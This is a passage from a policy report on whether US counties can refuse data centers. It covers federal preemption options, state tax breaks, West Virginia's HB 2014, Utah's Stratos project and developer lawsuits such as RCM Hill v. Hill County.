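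The Natural Gas Act requires a company to get a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) before building an interstate gas pipeline. Once FERC approves the pipeline, local zoning cannot block it, and the company can use eminent domain to take private land for fair compensation. States keep some power through environmental permits. New York, for example, held up the Constitution Pipeline for years by refusing it a water-quality certification in 2016.

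Applying the pipeline model to data centers would take away the county's veto and let developers force farmers to sell. Congress gave pipeline companies the power of eminent domain because a pipeline has to cross hundreds of properties in a row, and a single owner could otherwise stop it or demand a huge price. A data center needs only one site, and its developer can usually look for another. Congress could offer the federal certificate without eminent domain, but a federal agency would still be deciding whether a particular farm should become an industrial campus. No federal agency has much experience making that kind of decision about private land.

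States normally decide whether to approve power transmission lines. In 2005 Congress authorized FERC to permit a line in certain corridors chosen by the Energy Department if a state fails to approve it within a year. FERC issued no permits under the program in its first 15 years. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that FERC could step in when a state delayed a decision but not when it rejected a line. Two years later another court threw out the first corridors because the department had not consulted the states properly or studied the environmental effects.

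Congress changed the law in 2021 so that FERC could act after a state refused a power line, and the permitting act that Trump signed on December 3 expands federal authority over some interstate lines again. If Congress copied the current model for data centers, the county would vote first and a federal agency could overrule it. The county would keep some bargaining power, since a developer might accept a lower building or quieter fans to avoid a second application. But opponents could challenge each step in court, and a developer might find it faster to try another county.

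The cell-tower model would suit data centers best. It deals with delay, which developers complain about, and leaves the choice of site to people who know the area. It needs no new federal siting agency, and a version covering all large construction projects could fit the exception for permitting reforms in Executive Order 14365. Counties should therefore probably watch for this form of preemption. It would do little for a developer whose project the county had good reasons to refuse, so an administration determined to build on a particular site would want something closer to the pipeline model.

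### A bill against federal preemption

On August 20, 2026, Rep. Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 10119 to stop the federal government from overriding local decisions. He wants residents to "have the final say over any proposed project", according to his office's *Barrett Introduces Bills to Protect Local Communities from Data Center Overreach* (2026). A companion bill would ban members of Congress from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers.

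Center for American Progress Action pointed out that Barrett and other Republicans who campaigned on local control of data centers in 2026 had voted for the House's 2025 budget bill, which included the AI moratorium. The group wrote this before the midterms to embarrass them, and some may never have thought of the moratorium as a zoning measure. But their change of emphasis suggests that a preemption bill that openly mentioned zoning would have trouble even among Republicans.

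The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (H.R. 10119, 2026) has one operative sentence, which forbids the head of a federal agency to "override, bypass, or displace" state or local authority over land use, zoning, siting or permitting for data centers on non-federal land. It also forbids agencies to make federal funds for those data centers conditional on a state or county giving up that authority.

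The bill would therefore stop an agency from offering a loan for the 300-megawatt campus on condition that the county give up its rezoning vote. It would not clearly stop an agency from withholding broadband or highway money if the county refused, because that money is not "for such data centers". It also would not have helped Boulder City, where the project was on federal land. A separate bill, H.R. 9262, also aims to protect local zoning of data centers and would tie federal tax incentives to agreements with the community, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Local Control Protection Act* (2026).

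H.R. 10119 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day Barrett introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 10119* (2026). Even if it passed, a later Congress could repeal it or write an exception into a new law. For now it would mostly forbid agencies from doing what they already have no power to do. State legislatures could still take zoning power away from their counties.

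## State tax breaks and state limits on county control

A state that wants data centers can give its counties reasons to accept them or use preemption to take away their power to refuse. Tax breaks are far more common than preemption, but they mainly attract developers to the state, and some reduce what a county gains from approving a project.

### Who pays for the tax breaks

A data center company pays sales tax when it buys servers. It also pays property tax every year on its land, its buildings and, in many states, its servers.

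States grant the sales-tax exemptions, so state treasuries bear most of the cost. A property-tax abatement cuts a project's property tax for a set number of years. Counties and cities often grant abatements themselves, but a legislature can achieve much the same result by requiring assessors to value servers at a fraction of their cost. Everyone who relies on property tax then loses revenue, including school districts.

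Texas exempts qualifying data centers from its 6.25% state sales tax. The longest exemption lasts 20 years and requires a project to invest at least $500 million over five years and create at least 40 jobs. If the developer of such a project bought $6 billion of servers, the state would give up $375 million. Local sales taxes of up to 2% would still apply, so local governments could collect as much as $120 million.

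The research group Good Jobs First projects that the Texas exemption will cost close to $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). At a 6.25% tax rate, that is the tax on about $53 billion of purchases, almost nine times the purchases of the developer described above.

Texas would not collect the whole $3.3 billion if it ended the exemption, because some companies would build in another state. Thirty-seven other states also offer incentives. If all of them repealed their tax breaks together, they would probably lose few data centers, but a state that repeals alone risks losing projects to its neighbors. That risk makes repeal difficult even for legislators who think the exemption wastes money.

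A county board has more reason to care about property tax. *Tax Impact of Data Centers on Local Communities* (Muchow, 2026), a briefing for West Virginia's treasurer, compares how four states tax data center equipment. Ohio and Pennsylvania fully exempt it. Virginia assesses it at 60% of cost in the first year, a share that falls to 5% from the sixth year on. West Virginia values it at 5% of cost from the start and taxes only 60% of that value.

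Over six years, the equipment values that a Virginia county can tax each year add up to 165% of the original cost, compared with 18% in West Virginia and nothing in Pennsylvania. Tax rates also vary, but this difference explains much of why Loudoun County's supervisors approved so many data centers. A Pennsylvania township that accepts a data center gets the same noise and traffic but can tax only the land and buildings.

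### States that have cut their tax breaks

In 2025, Minnesota ended its sales-tax exemption for data centers' electricity but extended the exemption for their equipment. Ohio's legislature voted the same year to end its exemption, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal. South Dakota, which had few large data centers to lose, went furthest. In March 2026 it passed a law that bars the state from granting tax exemptions to data centers, according to Thompson and Richesin (2026), in *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026*.

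Other states have considered cuts. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker proposed a two-year pause on new data center tax credits in February 2026, and a South Carolina bill would revoke every incentive for new data centers. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico campaigned on ending the $3.3 billion exemption. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented being told there was no money for their schools while the state gave billions to data centers.

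The argument in Ohio has continued since the veto. The advocacy group Innovation Ohio estimates that the state loses $150 million or more a year. Sen. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, publicly asked ARK Data Centers to give up its tax break, which he said was worth $4.5 million on a $136 million expansion. That is about 3% of the cost, which may well be too little to determine whether the company expands.

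Repealing a tax exemption gives a county no new power, but fewer developers may apply, and those who do may be less likely to have chosen the state for its taxes. Rep. Titus used similar reasoning when she asked Nevada's governor to hold off on tax abatements for data centers on public land.

### West Virginia's House Bill 2014

West Virginia's legislature passed House Bill 2014 in April 2025, in the last hours of its session. The Senate vote was 32 to 1, WVOW Radio reported. The law took effect on July 11, 2025, and is meant to attract data centers and microgrids to power them, according to The Intelligencer's *Site Certification Rules Released for West Virginia's New Data Center Microgrid Law* (2025). A microgrid is a small power network that can run separately from the public grid. Legislators also cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks, The Regulatory Review notes.

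The law covers data centers whose computing equipment needs at least 90 megawatts. The developer notifies the state that its project meets the definition, and the state certifies the project within 14 days, according to the West Virginia Data Economy Office's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025). The state's secretary of commerce, who is responsible for certification, does not have to decide whether the site is a good place for the project, because the definition concerns its size, ownership, use and opening date. Anything the company marks as confidential business information is exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act.

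For the 300-megawatt campus, this would replace a rezoning process of a year or more with a two-week check. The West Virginia Code's *§5B-2-21b. Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects* frees a certified data center from:

- county and city rules on zoning, land use, noise, lighting and views;
- local building permits, inspections and code enforcement; and
- local license requirements.

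The legislature also states in the section that it intends to "occupy the whole field" of regulating these projects, which makes it hard for a county to adopt a kind of rule that is not on the list. The state building code still applies, but local inspectors cannot enforce it.

The county keeps its taxes, its fees for services such as ambulances, its charges for water and sewers, and at least one environmental duty. In October 2026, Berkeley County officials learned that they were still responsible for complying with federal stormwater rules at data center sites (McElhinny, 2026, *As county officials navigate loss of local control at data center sites*). That may let them insist on a larger drainage pond, but it does not give them a vote on the project.

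Delegate Joe Funkhouser, who voted against the bill, supported bringing data centers to the state but pointed out that strong zoning in Loudoun County had not slowed their growth there, Pearson reported. This is a good objection if the purpose is to attract investment, but Loudoun already had a cluster of data centers and the fiber-optic lines to serve them, so developers would put up with its hearings. A state with neither has to offer something else, and could offer developers more certainty about approval.

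### Where the tax money goes

HB 2014 also redirects property tax. County commissions and school boards set regular levies, and voters can approve extra ones. The West Virginia Code's *§11-6N-4. Special Rules for Tax Distribution of High Impact Data Centers* divides the new regular-levy revenue from a certified project. Half goes to a fund for cutting the state income tax, 30% to the host county and 10% to all counties by population. The remaining 10% goes in equal parts to a grant fund and a fund for the electric grid.

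Muchow calculates the tax on a $10 billion project that Penzance Management plans in Berkeley County, with $4 billion of buildings and $6 billion of equipment. Under the 5% rule, the equipment counts as only $300 million. West Virginia taxes 60% of the combined $4.3 billion, or $2.58 billion. At the local rate of about 2.42%, the tax is $62.4 million a year.

| Recipient | Millions of dollars a year |
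|---|---|
| Berkeley County schools, from levies that voters approved | 28.3 |
| State income tax reduction fund | 17.0 |
| Berkeley County Commission | 10.2 |
| All 55 county commissions | 3.4 |
| Economic grant fund | 1.7 |
| Electric grid fund | 1.7 |

Including its share of the all-county money, the Berkeley commission would receive nearly $10.5 million, or about 17% of the total. That would still increase its revenue by a third. If the usual statewide shares applied instead, the commission would get about $13.8 million and the schools another $20 million from the regular levies.

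The county gives up far more revenue through the state's valuation rule for servers than through the income tax fund. If West Virginia valued the $6 billion of equipment at its full cost, the equipment would bring in $87 million in its first year instead of $4.4 million. The gap would shrink in later years because servers lose value quickly.

Berkeley's schools do well because the county's voters approved extra levies, which Tucker County's schools don't have. Allen, Bastress and O'Leary (2025) consider a hypothetical $2 billion data center in Tucker County in *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities, Local Governments, and Schools*. Under the old law, the county commission would have received about $6.2 million a year and the schools $9.3 million. Under HB 2014, the commission would get $4.7 million and the schools nothing. State aid would make up most of the schools' loss, but they would still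 be $1,914 per pupil worse off than under the old law.

Allen and colleagues also think the split is unconstitutional. West Virginia's constitution caps the state's own property tax at one cent per $100 of value, and they argue that HB 2014 breaks the cap by turning local taxes into state ones. The state could reply that the counties still levy the tax and the legislature only decides how to distribute it. If a court ruled against the state on those grounds, the counties might get their money back, but the ruling would not restore their zoning power.

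The tax split could also make counties less cooperative. One local official warned legislators that counties would "shy away from these types of projects" if they lost both control and revenue. Under HB 2014, however, a reluctant county can do little to stop such projects.

### What followed in Tucker County and elsewhere

In March 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill, Tucker County residents learned that Fundamental Data, a Virginia company, wanted to build a gas plant and data center between Thomas and Davis, two small towns that depend on outdoor tourism. The complex could cover 10,000 acres and store 30 million gallons of diesel as backup fuel, according to *WV Intermediate Court dismisses environmental groups' challenges to Fundamental Data permit* (Coyne, 2026).

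The opponents have focused on the state air permit the company obtained in summer 2025. The state's Air Quality Board rejected all but one of their objections, as Schulz reported in *Regulators Reaffirm Approval For Microgrid Generator, Data Center In Tucker County*. In August 2026 an appeals court dismissed their case because it belonged in the state supreme court, without considering whether the permit was lawful. The opponents planned to take the case there next, and the permit remains valid.

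Fundamental Data had not applied for certification under HB 2014 by then. The company said the law did not yet cover the project, which was still "conceptual". The code bars local rules for *certified* data centers, so HB 2014 may not yet have displaced any local rule for this one. But the company could obtain certification within about two weeks of notifying the state, so any ordinance Tucker County passed in the meantime would have very little lasting effect.

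Projects elsewhere in the state are further along. By September 2026 the state had six large data centers in development and had certified two in Mason County, including the 2-gigawatt Monarch campus, according to *Second Certified Data Center Announced For Mason County* (Schulz, 2026). None of the certified projects was operating by late October. Mason County's commission president, Rick Handley, does not oppose data centers and appreciates Monarch's job training, but he said companies "can put as many as they want to" in the county, according to *Morrisey's data center plan promises communities a voice in the process* (Johnson, 2026).

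Governor Patrick Morrisey's 20-year plan for data centers, announced in August 2026, promises collaboration with local communities, but the law doesn't back up key parts of it. Putnam County tried to set its own terms in September, after Google announced a data center there. *Data center construction continues despite local pushback* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commissioners passed a resolution saying they expect developers to pay for utilities, protect water and limit light and noise. The county could not force Google to comply, but the company may choose to, since it has a reputation to protect and needs to work with the county for decades.

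Opinion in the legislature may be changing too. By June 2026, both Republicans and Democrats were speaking out against data center and power line projects that they thought took more from the state than they gave back (Schulz, 2026, *Lawmakers Increasingly Voice Opposition To Energy Projects*). Repealing the law would take a majority of legislators, and only one senator voted against it.

### Pennsylvania's model ordinance

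Pennsylvania's House passed a much weaker measure, House Bill 2151, in April 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would give municipalities a model zoning ordinance for data centers that they could adopt, change or ignore, according to Development Docket's *Pennsylvania House Passes Model Ordinance to Speed Data Center Development* (2026). Governor Josh Shapiro supported the bill while local zoning was stalling many of the more than 20 large data centers proposed in the state.

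Food & Water Watch argues that the model would weaken local control anyway, because developers could cite it in court as the standard of what is reasonable. For example, if the model recommended a 300-foot buffer between a data center and the nearest house and a township required 1,000 feet, the developer could use the difference to argue that the township's rule is unreasonable.

This concern is more serious in Pennsylvania than in most states. Pennsylvania courts generally expect a municipality to allow every lawful type of land use somewhere within its borders, and a developer can challenge an ordinance that excludes one. A strict township could therefore be slightly worse off if the state publishes a model ordinance. But a township with no data center rules is the most vulnerable to such a challenge, and a free model ordinance would let it decide where data centers go before a developer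 does. The bill could easily be a net gain for a rural township with a part-time solicitor.

### Utah's Stratos project

Utah's Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state agency, can take over land-use control from a county. The legislature created it in 2007 to support development near military bases, according to Utah Public Radio's *How Utah policy changes cleared a path for Stratos data center project* (2026). A MIDA project area must include military land. It may also include private land in unincorporated areas, even if that land doesn't touch the military land, as long as the landowner and the county agree.

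MIDA used this power for Stratos, a plan by the investor Kevin O'Leary to build data centers and power plants on about 40,000 acres of private land in Box Elder County. The Utah Governor's Office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area* that the Air Force had asked MIDA to find sites for independent power and computing.

On April 24, 2026, the board of the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) unanimously adopted the project plan, a land-use code and an agreement with the developer in about an hour. It also set an energy tax of 0.5%, below the 6% maximum. The authority's *MIDA Loan Approval Committee Meeting DRAFT Minutes* (2026) record that the plan would not take effect until the county consented.

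The county commission consented on May 4 as a crowd booed. The commissioners could have refused, but under Utah law their consent is irrevocable, according to the text of the statute on FindLaw. The Utah Code's *Authority Creation and Powers* also exempts land in a project area from county ordinances, including those on land use and health.

Commissioner Lee Perry says Box Elder County could not have stopped the project. In KUER's *Box Elder's commissioners felt their hands were tied* (2026), he explained that the land was private, came with its own water rights and had no zoning. A developer that skipped MIDA could have taken its plans straight to the county's building official, who would have had 21 days to approve them and could have rejected them only on safety grounds. Perry thought a yes vote at least gave the county "a seat at the table".

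Box Elder County negotiated a 55-decibel noise limit, height restrictions and rules to keep the night sky dark for the data center it approved, according to Utah Public Radio's *Box Elder County approved the largest data center in the country* (2026). The state expects the county to receive $30 million a year at first and $108 million a year once the data center reaches full size. The county also recommends most members of the committee that reviews site plans.

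Perry is right that the county could not veto a data center outside MIDA, but he may have underestimated its veto over the MIDA project area. O'Leary told MIDA's board that Utah's leadership and ability to move quickly had made the project possible, which suggests that he valued the state's help. Without the project area, O'Leary would have lost MIDA's guarantees that the rules would not change and its power to issue bonds for roads and pipes. He might have built anyway, but a project that needs billions from outside investors might not survive a public refusal.

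The county could also restrict data centers through zoning, but it did so too late. In June the commissioners imposed a 180-day moratorium on data centers that exempted Stratos. On December 2, they banned data centers that need at least 10 megawatts of power or 10 acre-feet of water a year from unincorporated areas, and zoned the land that had no zoning, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* (2026). Stratos is exempt from these rules too. If the commissioners had adopted a moratorium in early April, before the developer filed any building plans, they might have been able to write zoning rules that covered Stratos.

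The county commission had the deciding vote on the state's version of the project but had no say over a private version because earlier commissioners had never zoned the land. Perry told KSL he wished the county had passed a zoning law years ago.

State agencies can still stop Stratos, since it needs air and water permits. The developer withdrew its first water application in May, after opponents focused on it. In June O'Leary agreed to a much smaller project, according to Sandor's *O'Leary agrees to dramatically reduce Stratos Project data center footprint* (2026). His company now plans to limit the first phase to 1.5 gigawatts of generation, but the total could eventually reach 9. Opponents failed to get the county's decision onto the November ballot, and three lawsuits were pending in October, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* (2026).

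The Stratos project has fared better than the politicians involved. Perry and another commissioner lost their Republican primaries in June, partly because of Stratos. Governor Spencer Cox, who had defended the need for data centers, said in August that the approval process was "not good" and called for changes at MIDA, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder data center process was 'not good,' Gov. Cox says* (2026). He wants a bigger role for his own office, which would not necessarily give counties more say.

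### Other states

Few states have passed laws specifically about who may refuse a data center, and they point in both directions.

| State | Measure | Effect on a county's power to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | Enacted April 2025 | Removes it for certified data centers of 90 megawatts or more |
| Utah | MIDA, created in 2007 | The county gives it up permanently by consenting to a project area |
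| Florida | Enacted by July 2026 | Protects it |
| South Dakota | Passed March 2026 | Bars the state from preempting local limits |
| Pennsylvania | Passed the House in April 2026 | Leaves it in place, but might influence judges |
| New Hampshire | Under consideration in July 2026 | Would limit it |

So one state preempts local zoning of data centers outright and two protect it. The Regulatory Review writes that "several" states limit what municipalities can do, but it seems to be counting more broadly, since it mentions states that cut permitting requirements, set deadlines for local decisions or narrow the grounds for refusal. A deadline, like the federal one for cell towers, still lets a board reject a project.

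A later legislature could repeal South Dakota's promise not to preempt, just as a later Congress could repeal Rep. Barrett's bill if it passed. The state law's main value to a county is political, since legislators who wanted to override local zoning would first have to vote openly to break the promise.

### Earlier fights over gas wells, wind and solar

Earlier fights over other unpopular industries help to show when a state puts up with local refusals and when it doesn't.

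In November 2014 voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing (fracking), a method of extracting gas by breaking up underground rock. In May 2015 the governor signed House Bill 40, which overrode the ban. The law lets cities regulate surface matters such as noise, traffic and the distance between wells and houses, but only if the rules are "commercially reasonable" and do not effectively prohibit drilling. Denton repealed its ban the next month.

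The legislature had strong reasons to act. Oil and gas companies paid billions of dollars a year in state taxes, and legislators worried that other cities would copy Denton. People who owned the gas under the city also had a grievance, because they could not move it to a place with looser rules.

Refusing a data center does less damage. A farmer who hoped to sell the land still has the farm, and the developer can look for another site in the same state. Texas also has less revenue at stake because it exempts servers from sales tax. Since it has no state property tax or personal income tax, the exemption gives up much of the revenue that might have made legislators want to protect the industry.

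In 2012 Pennsylvania's legislature passed Act 13, which required municipalities to allow gas wells in every zoning district, even residential ones. Drilling companies had complained about following different rules in hundreds of townships. Several municipalities sued, and in *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth* (2013) the state supreme court struck down the zoning provisions.

Three of the four justices in the majority relied on a clause of Pennsylvania's constitution that gives people a right to clean air and pure water. The fourth agreed with the result because he thought the law destroyed the protection that homeowners expect from zoning. A Pennsylvania law that forced townships to accept data centers in residential areas would face both objections. That may be partly why the House settled for a voluntary ordinance.

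Few state constitutions have such a clause, so opponents in most other states could not make this argument. West Virginia's constitution does not have one, which helps explain why the constitutional case against HB 2014 focuses on taxes.

In January 2023 Illinois barred counties from banning commercial wind and solar farms or setting stricter standards than the state's. A county can still hold a hearing, but it has to approve a project that complies. A Michigan law passed that November lets developers of large wind, solar or battery projects go to the state's Public Service Commission if the local government rejects a project that meets the state's standards.

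The Illinois legislature committed the state to clean electricity in 2021, and Michigan's did the same in the month it passed its siting law. Wind and solar farms need a lot of rural land, so local refusals threatened those targets. Democrats controlled both legislatures and had relatively few votes to lose, because much of the opposition came from rural counties that voted Republican.

### Would legislatures do the same for data centers?

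In Texas, Illinois and Michigan, local refusals threatened something the state already depended on or had written into law. No state has a comparable legal target for data centers. Governor Morrisey's plan for West Virginia to have 50 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2050 comes fairly close, because data centers would use much of the power, but it is a governor's strategy rather than a law.

West Virginia is also the exception to the pattern. Its legislature acted to compete with other states for projects, not to protect the industry from widespread local bans. Other states could do the same, and the 32-1 vote suggests it was politically easy in April 2025.

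A state law overriding local zoning would probably be harder to pass now. Gas wells and wind farms mostly annoy people who live nearby, but voters across a state may blame data centers for their electricity bills. After the November 2026 elections, Ruddock reported that the incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine had called for pauses on new data centers. They may be reluctant to sign a bill that overrides local zoning.

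Ohio may provide an early test of state limits on local control. Voters in ten Ohio cities and villages approved charter changes against large data centers in November, much as Denton's voters did against fracking. The state supreme court ruled in 2015 that a city could not use its own permit rules to block a gas well that had a state permit, but that decision depended on a state law that put one agency in charge of wells. The legislature would have to pass a similar law for data centers for the same reasoning to apply.

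A state has little need to override county refusals while most developers can find another town. Refusals do a state little harm as long as enough of its counties approve projects, because the investment moves a few miles and the state still gets the credit for it. If so many counties refused that companies began to leave the state, legislators would face the kind of pressure that Texas legislators faced. Local control is therefore safest while refusals are scattered and don't limit how much the industry can build.

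Legislators would probably prefer the Illinois approach to West Virginia's. They could set statewide standards for noise, water use and distance from houses, let counties hold hearings, and require counties to approve any data center that met the standards. That would be easier to defend to voters than a 14-day certification with no hearing, and it would remove the county's veto over compliant projects just as effectively.

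## Developers' lawsuits against local bans

A developer that loses a county vote can sue without waiting for a legislature to override local zoning, which few have done for data centers. An ordinary refusal to rezone is hard to overturn because judges defer to elected boards. A moratorium or ban gives the developer more grounds to sue because it applies to every project regardless of its merits. Developers across the country have filed federal suits alleging that new moratoriums target them and violate their right to due process, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*.

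### What the developer has to prove

**No authority under state law.** The developer argues that the county never had the power to pass the ordinance, and must show that neither the state constitution nor any statute grants it, expressly or by implication. If the developer succeeds, the ordinance is void, however good the county's reasons were. Moratoriums are vulnerable to this claim because many zoning statutes do not mention them. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2001 that a township could not suspend development applications while it rewrote its plans. A county that has the power should name the statute in its ordinance and follow the required notice and hearing procedures.

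**Vested rights.** A developer with a vested right can finish its project under the old rules. Most states require a valid permit and substantial spending in reliance on it, though Washington State protects a developer once it files a complete permit application. An option on a farm and a few engineering studies are usually not enough. A county can avoid most of these claims by exempting projects that already have permits, but the exempt project may be the one that alarmed residents. In Box Elder County, for example, the new ban does not cover the Stratos project.

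**Due process.** The Fourteenth Amendment bars local governments from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. A developer must first show that it had a property interest, and many federal courts find none in a permit that officials were free to refuse. It must then prove that the county used an unfair procedure or acted arbitrarily. Either is hard to prove, because a board can normally pass a general law without giving each affected company its own hearing, and judges accept almost any rational purpose. A county can strengthen its defense by recording its reasons, such as a utility's estimate of spare water capacity, and by offering waivers under clear standards.

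**Unlawful exclusion.** Pennsylvania and a few other states bar municipalities from excluding a lawful land use. In Pennsylvania, a developer must show that the ordinance excludes data centers, either in its text or in practice, and the municipality must then justify the exclusion. Under Michigan's statute, the developer must also show a need for the use in the municipality or the surrounding area.

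A local government's best defense against these lawsuits is to allow data centers on some land with enough space and power, and to require a special-use permit there. A Pennsylvania township that discovers a gap in its ordinance can also declare the ordinance invalid and take 180 days to fix it. During that time, developers cannot use the gap against the township.

### When a temporary halt takes property

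The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A regulation can be a taking even if the owner keeps the land. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economic use of land normally requires compensation. A data center ban seldom goes that far, because the owner can still use the land for other purposes, such as farming.

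A moratorium is harder to classify because it may temporarily stop all building. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners argued that a 32-month halt on building near Lake Tahoe automatically entitled them to payment. The Court disagreed because the land would recover its value when the halt ended. But it suggested that judges should be especially skeptical of a moratorium longer than a year.

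Judges instead weigh three questions from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city stopped a railroad company from building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal:

- How much value did the owner lose?
- Did the rule upset expectations on which the owner had reasonably spent money?
- Did the government spread the burden widely for a public purpose, or did it single out one owner?

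Owners usually lose under this test, as the railroad company did. If a county paused data centers for nine months to study its groundwater, the developer of the 300-megawatt campus would have a weak claim. The claim would be stronger if the county kept renewing the pause and never commissioned the study. A carefully drafted moratorium therefore sets an end date and lists the work to be finished by then.

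Repealing the ordinance does not necessarily end the county's liability. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a government must pay for the period during which a rule took property, even if it later withdraws the rule. Owners have been able to take these claims straight to federal court since *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019).

### RCM Hill v. Hill County

On May 12, 2026, the commissioners court of Hill County, Texas, the county's elected governing board, voted 3-2 for a one-year moratorium on data centers and energy projects outside city limits. Several developers had approached the county in the weeks before the vote, and Commissioner Jim Holcomb feared for water supplies and quality of life, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026).

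One company, RCM Hill, had contracts to buy more than 800 acres from four landowners for over $80 million. It planned a 1,235-megawatt data center, about four times the size of the campus in the example. The day after the vote it demanded a repeal, and on May 27 it sued in federal court in Waco. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) names the county, County Judge Shane Brassell and the two commissioners who voted with him. It alleges a lack of authority on the county's part, a taking, due process violations and a breach of the Texas constitution's ban on retroactive laws, and puts the county's potential liability at more than $100 million.

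RCM Hill was in a hurry to stay in Batch Zero, a one-time study of large new customers being prepared by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's power grid. To stay in the study, a developer had to attest by July 10 that it held every discretionary local approval or needed none. It also had to post a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, or $61.75 million for this project. RCM Hill said it could not make the attestation while the moratorium stood, and that missing the study would delay the project by a year or more. A developer could therefore lose its place in the queue for power because of a county moratorium, even if a judge later declared the moratorium void.

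The takings claim was less impressive than the $100 million suggests. It would probably have turned on the *Penn Central* questions:

| Question | RCM Hill's argument | The county's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lost value | Land priced at about $100,000 an acre for a data center was worth about $7,100 as farmland | The company had not yet bought the land, and the halt was for one year |
| Expectations | Brassell had confirmed in writing that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit | The letter described the current rules and did not promise to keep them |
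| Kind of action | The moratorium singled out data center projects, and the county had no power to pass it | It covered every such project outside city limits, and energy projects too |

RCM Hill had spent less than $1 million, so most of the $100 million would have been for profits it had not yet made. It also argued that its purchase contracts were property and that the moratorium had made them worthless. But the Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government does not take a contract merely by making it impossible to perform.

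The claim that the county lacked authority was much stronger. According to the complaint, Brassell said of the moratorium at the public hearing, "it's illegal," and then voted for it. Holcomb, who proposed it, agreed that it was against the law. The county attorney told the commissioners that revising it would not help because he did not believe they had the power to enact it. The recording of these remarks seriously weakens the county's defense.

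This lack of power may also have helped RCM Hill's due process claim. The complaint cites a 1989 appeals court decision to argue that an option to buy land can be property. The developer in that case lost because the village had discretion to refuse its permit. Hill County had no such discretion, so RCM Hill had a better argument that it was entitled to build.

On June 4, after 23 days, the commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium. Holcomb and Commissioner Larry Crumpton said they were voting yes because of the liability, according to The Lakelander's *County rescinds data center moratorium* (2026). The commissioners replaced the moratorium with a checklist that residents had proposed. Before asking the county for a tax abatement, a road agreement or any other discretionary decision, a developer must submit studies of water, noise, emissions and traffic, and put money in escrow for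 the county to hire its own engineers.

The law firm K&L Gates thinks this kind of rule is harder to challenge than a ban, though its *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) notes that the county's authority for the checklist is also uncertain. The county's legal position is probably strongest when it requires the studies in return for something it can refuse, such as a tax abatement, but a developer that wants nothing from the county has less reason to comply.

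The suit was still pending on June 9, after the repeal, according to The Lakelander's *federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026). By mid-July RCM Hill had withdrawn it, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's attorney fees, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the moratorium was lawful or whether the county owed compensation.

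Brassell told KXXV that the lawsuit felt like a loss in many ways but had revealed projects the county hadn't known about. *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026) reported his earlier statement that some of the less desirable developers left during the moratorium. If he is right, the county got some benefit for its $100,000. But developers have now seen Hill County repeal a moratorium within about a week of a lawsuit, so a second moratorium would probably deter fewer of them.

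### Can a Texas county impose a moratorium?

Unlike Texas cities, most Texas counties cannot zone. This matters because at least 248 data centers are planned in the state, nearly half of them outside city limits, according to Martinez, Tauber and colleagues (2026) in *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county*.

The case against county moratoriums rests on Dillon's Rule, which the Texas Supreme Court reaffirmed for counties in *State v. Hollins* (2020). No statute expressly lets counties pause industrial construction, so a county would have to show that a pause was indispensable to a power it does have. A county would have difficulty arguing that it cannot maintain its roads or review its subdivisions without a pause.

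Supporters of moratoriums have looked for authority in public health law. In 2023 a Franklin County commissioner who wanted to pause solar farms cited a statute that lets a commissioners court "enforce any law that is reasonably necessary to protect the public health". The Texas Attorney General issued an opinion on the question that August. According to Mondaq's *Texas AG provides guidance on local efforts to curb solar development*, the office reasoned that enforcing a law means carrying out an existing one, whereas a moratorium creates a new one. The opinion did not rule out every moratorium and does not bind courts, but its reasoning applies equally to data centers.

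Supporters of a six-month data center moratorium in Hood County relied on part of a Local Government Code chapter that gives some counties limited zoning authority, according to Texas Policy Research's *Is the State Sovereign?*. Shortly before the vote in February 2026, the commissioners learned that two Republican state legislators had asked Attorney General Ken Paxton to investigate any county that tried to impose a moratorium. The legislators wrote that counties have no constitutional authority to impose one, Texas Scorecard's *Hood County rejects citizen pleas for moratorium on data centers* reported. The commissioners rejected the moratorium 3-2.

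Hood and Delta counties then asked Paxton for formal opinions on their powers, according to a March notice published by the Texas Secretary of State. Hood County was still waiting on August 11, when *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (Love, 2026) reported that the industry had donated to his Senate race. His office had taken a narrow view of county moratoriums three years earlier, so we can't infer from the donations how he would have answered.

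K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) calls the lack of authority to impose moratoriums perhaps the strongest argument against Texas counties. That seems right, and it limits how far the Hill County case applies elsewhere. A county in a state that clearly authorizes moratoriums would face only the weaker claims about property and due process.

### Saline Township's settlement

Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,300 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan, had a better legal position than Hill County because Michigan townships can zone land. Related Digital wanted to rezone about 575 acres of farmland there for a 1.4-gigawatt data center that OpenAI and Oracle would use. In September 2025, the township board voted 4-1 against the rezoning.

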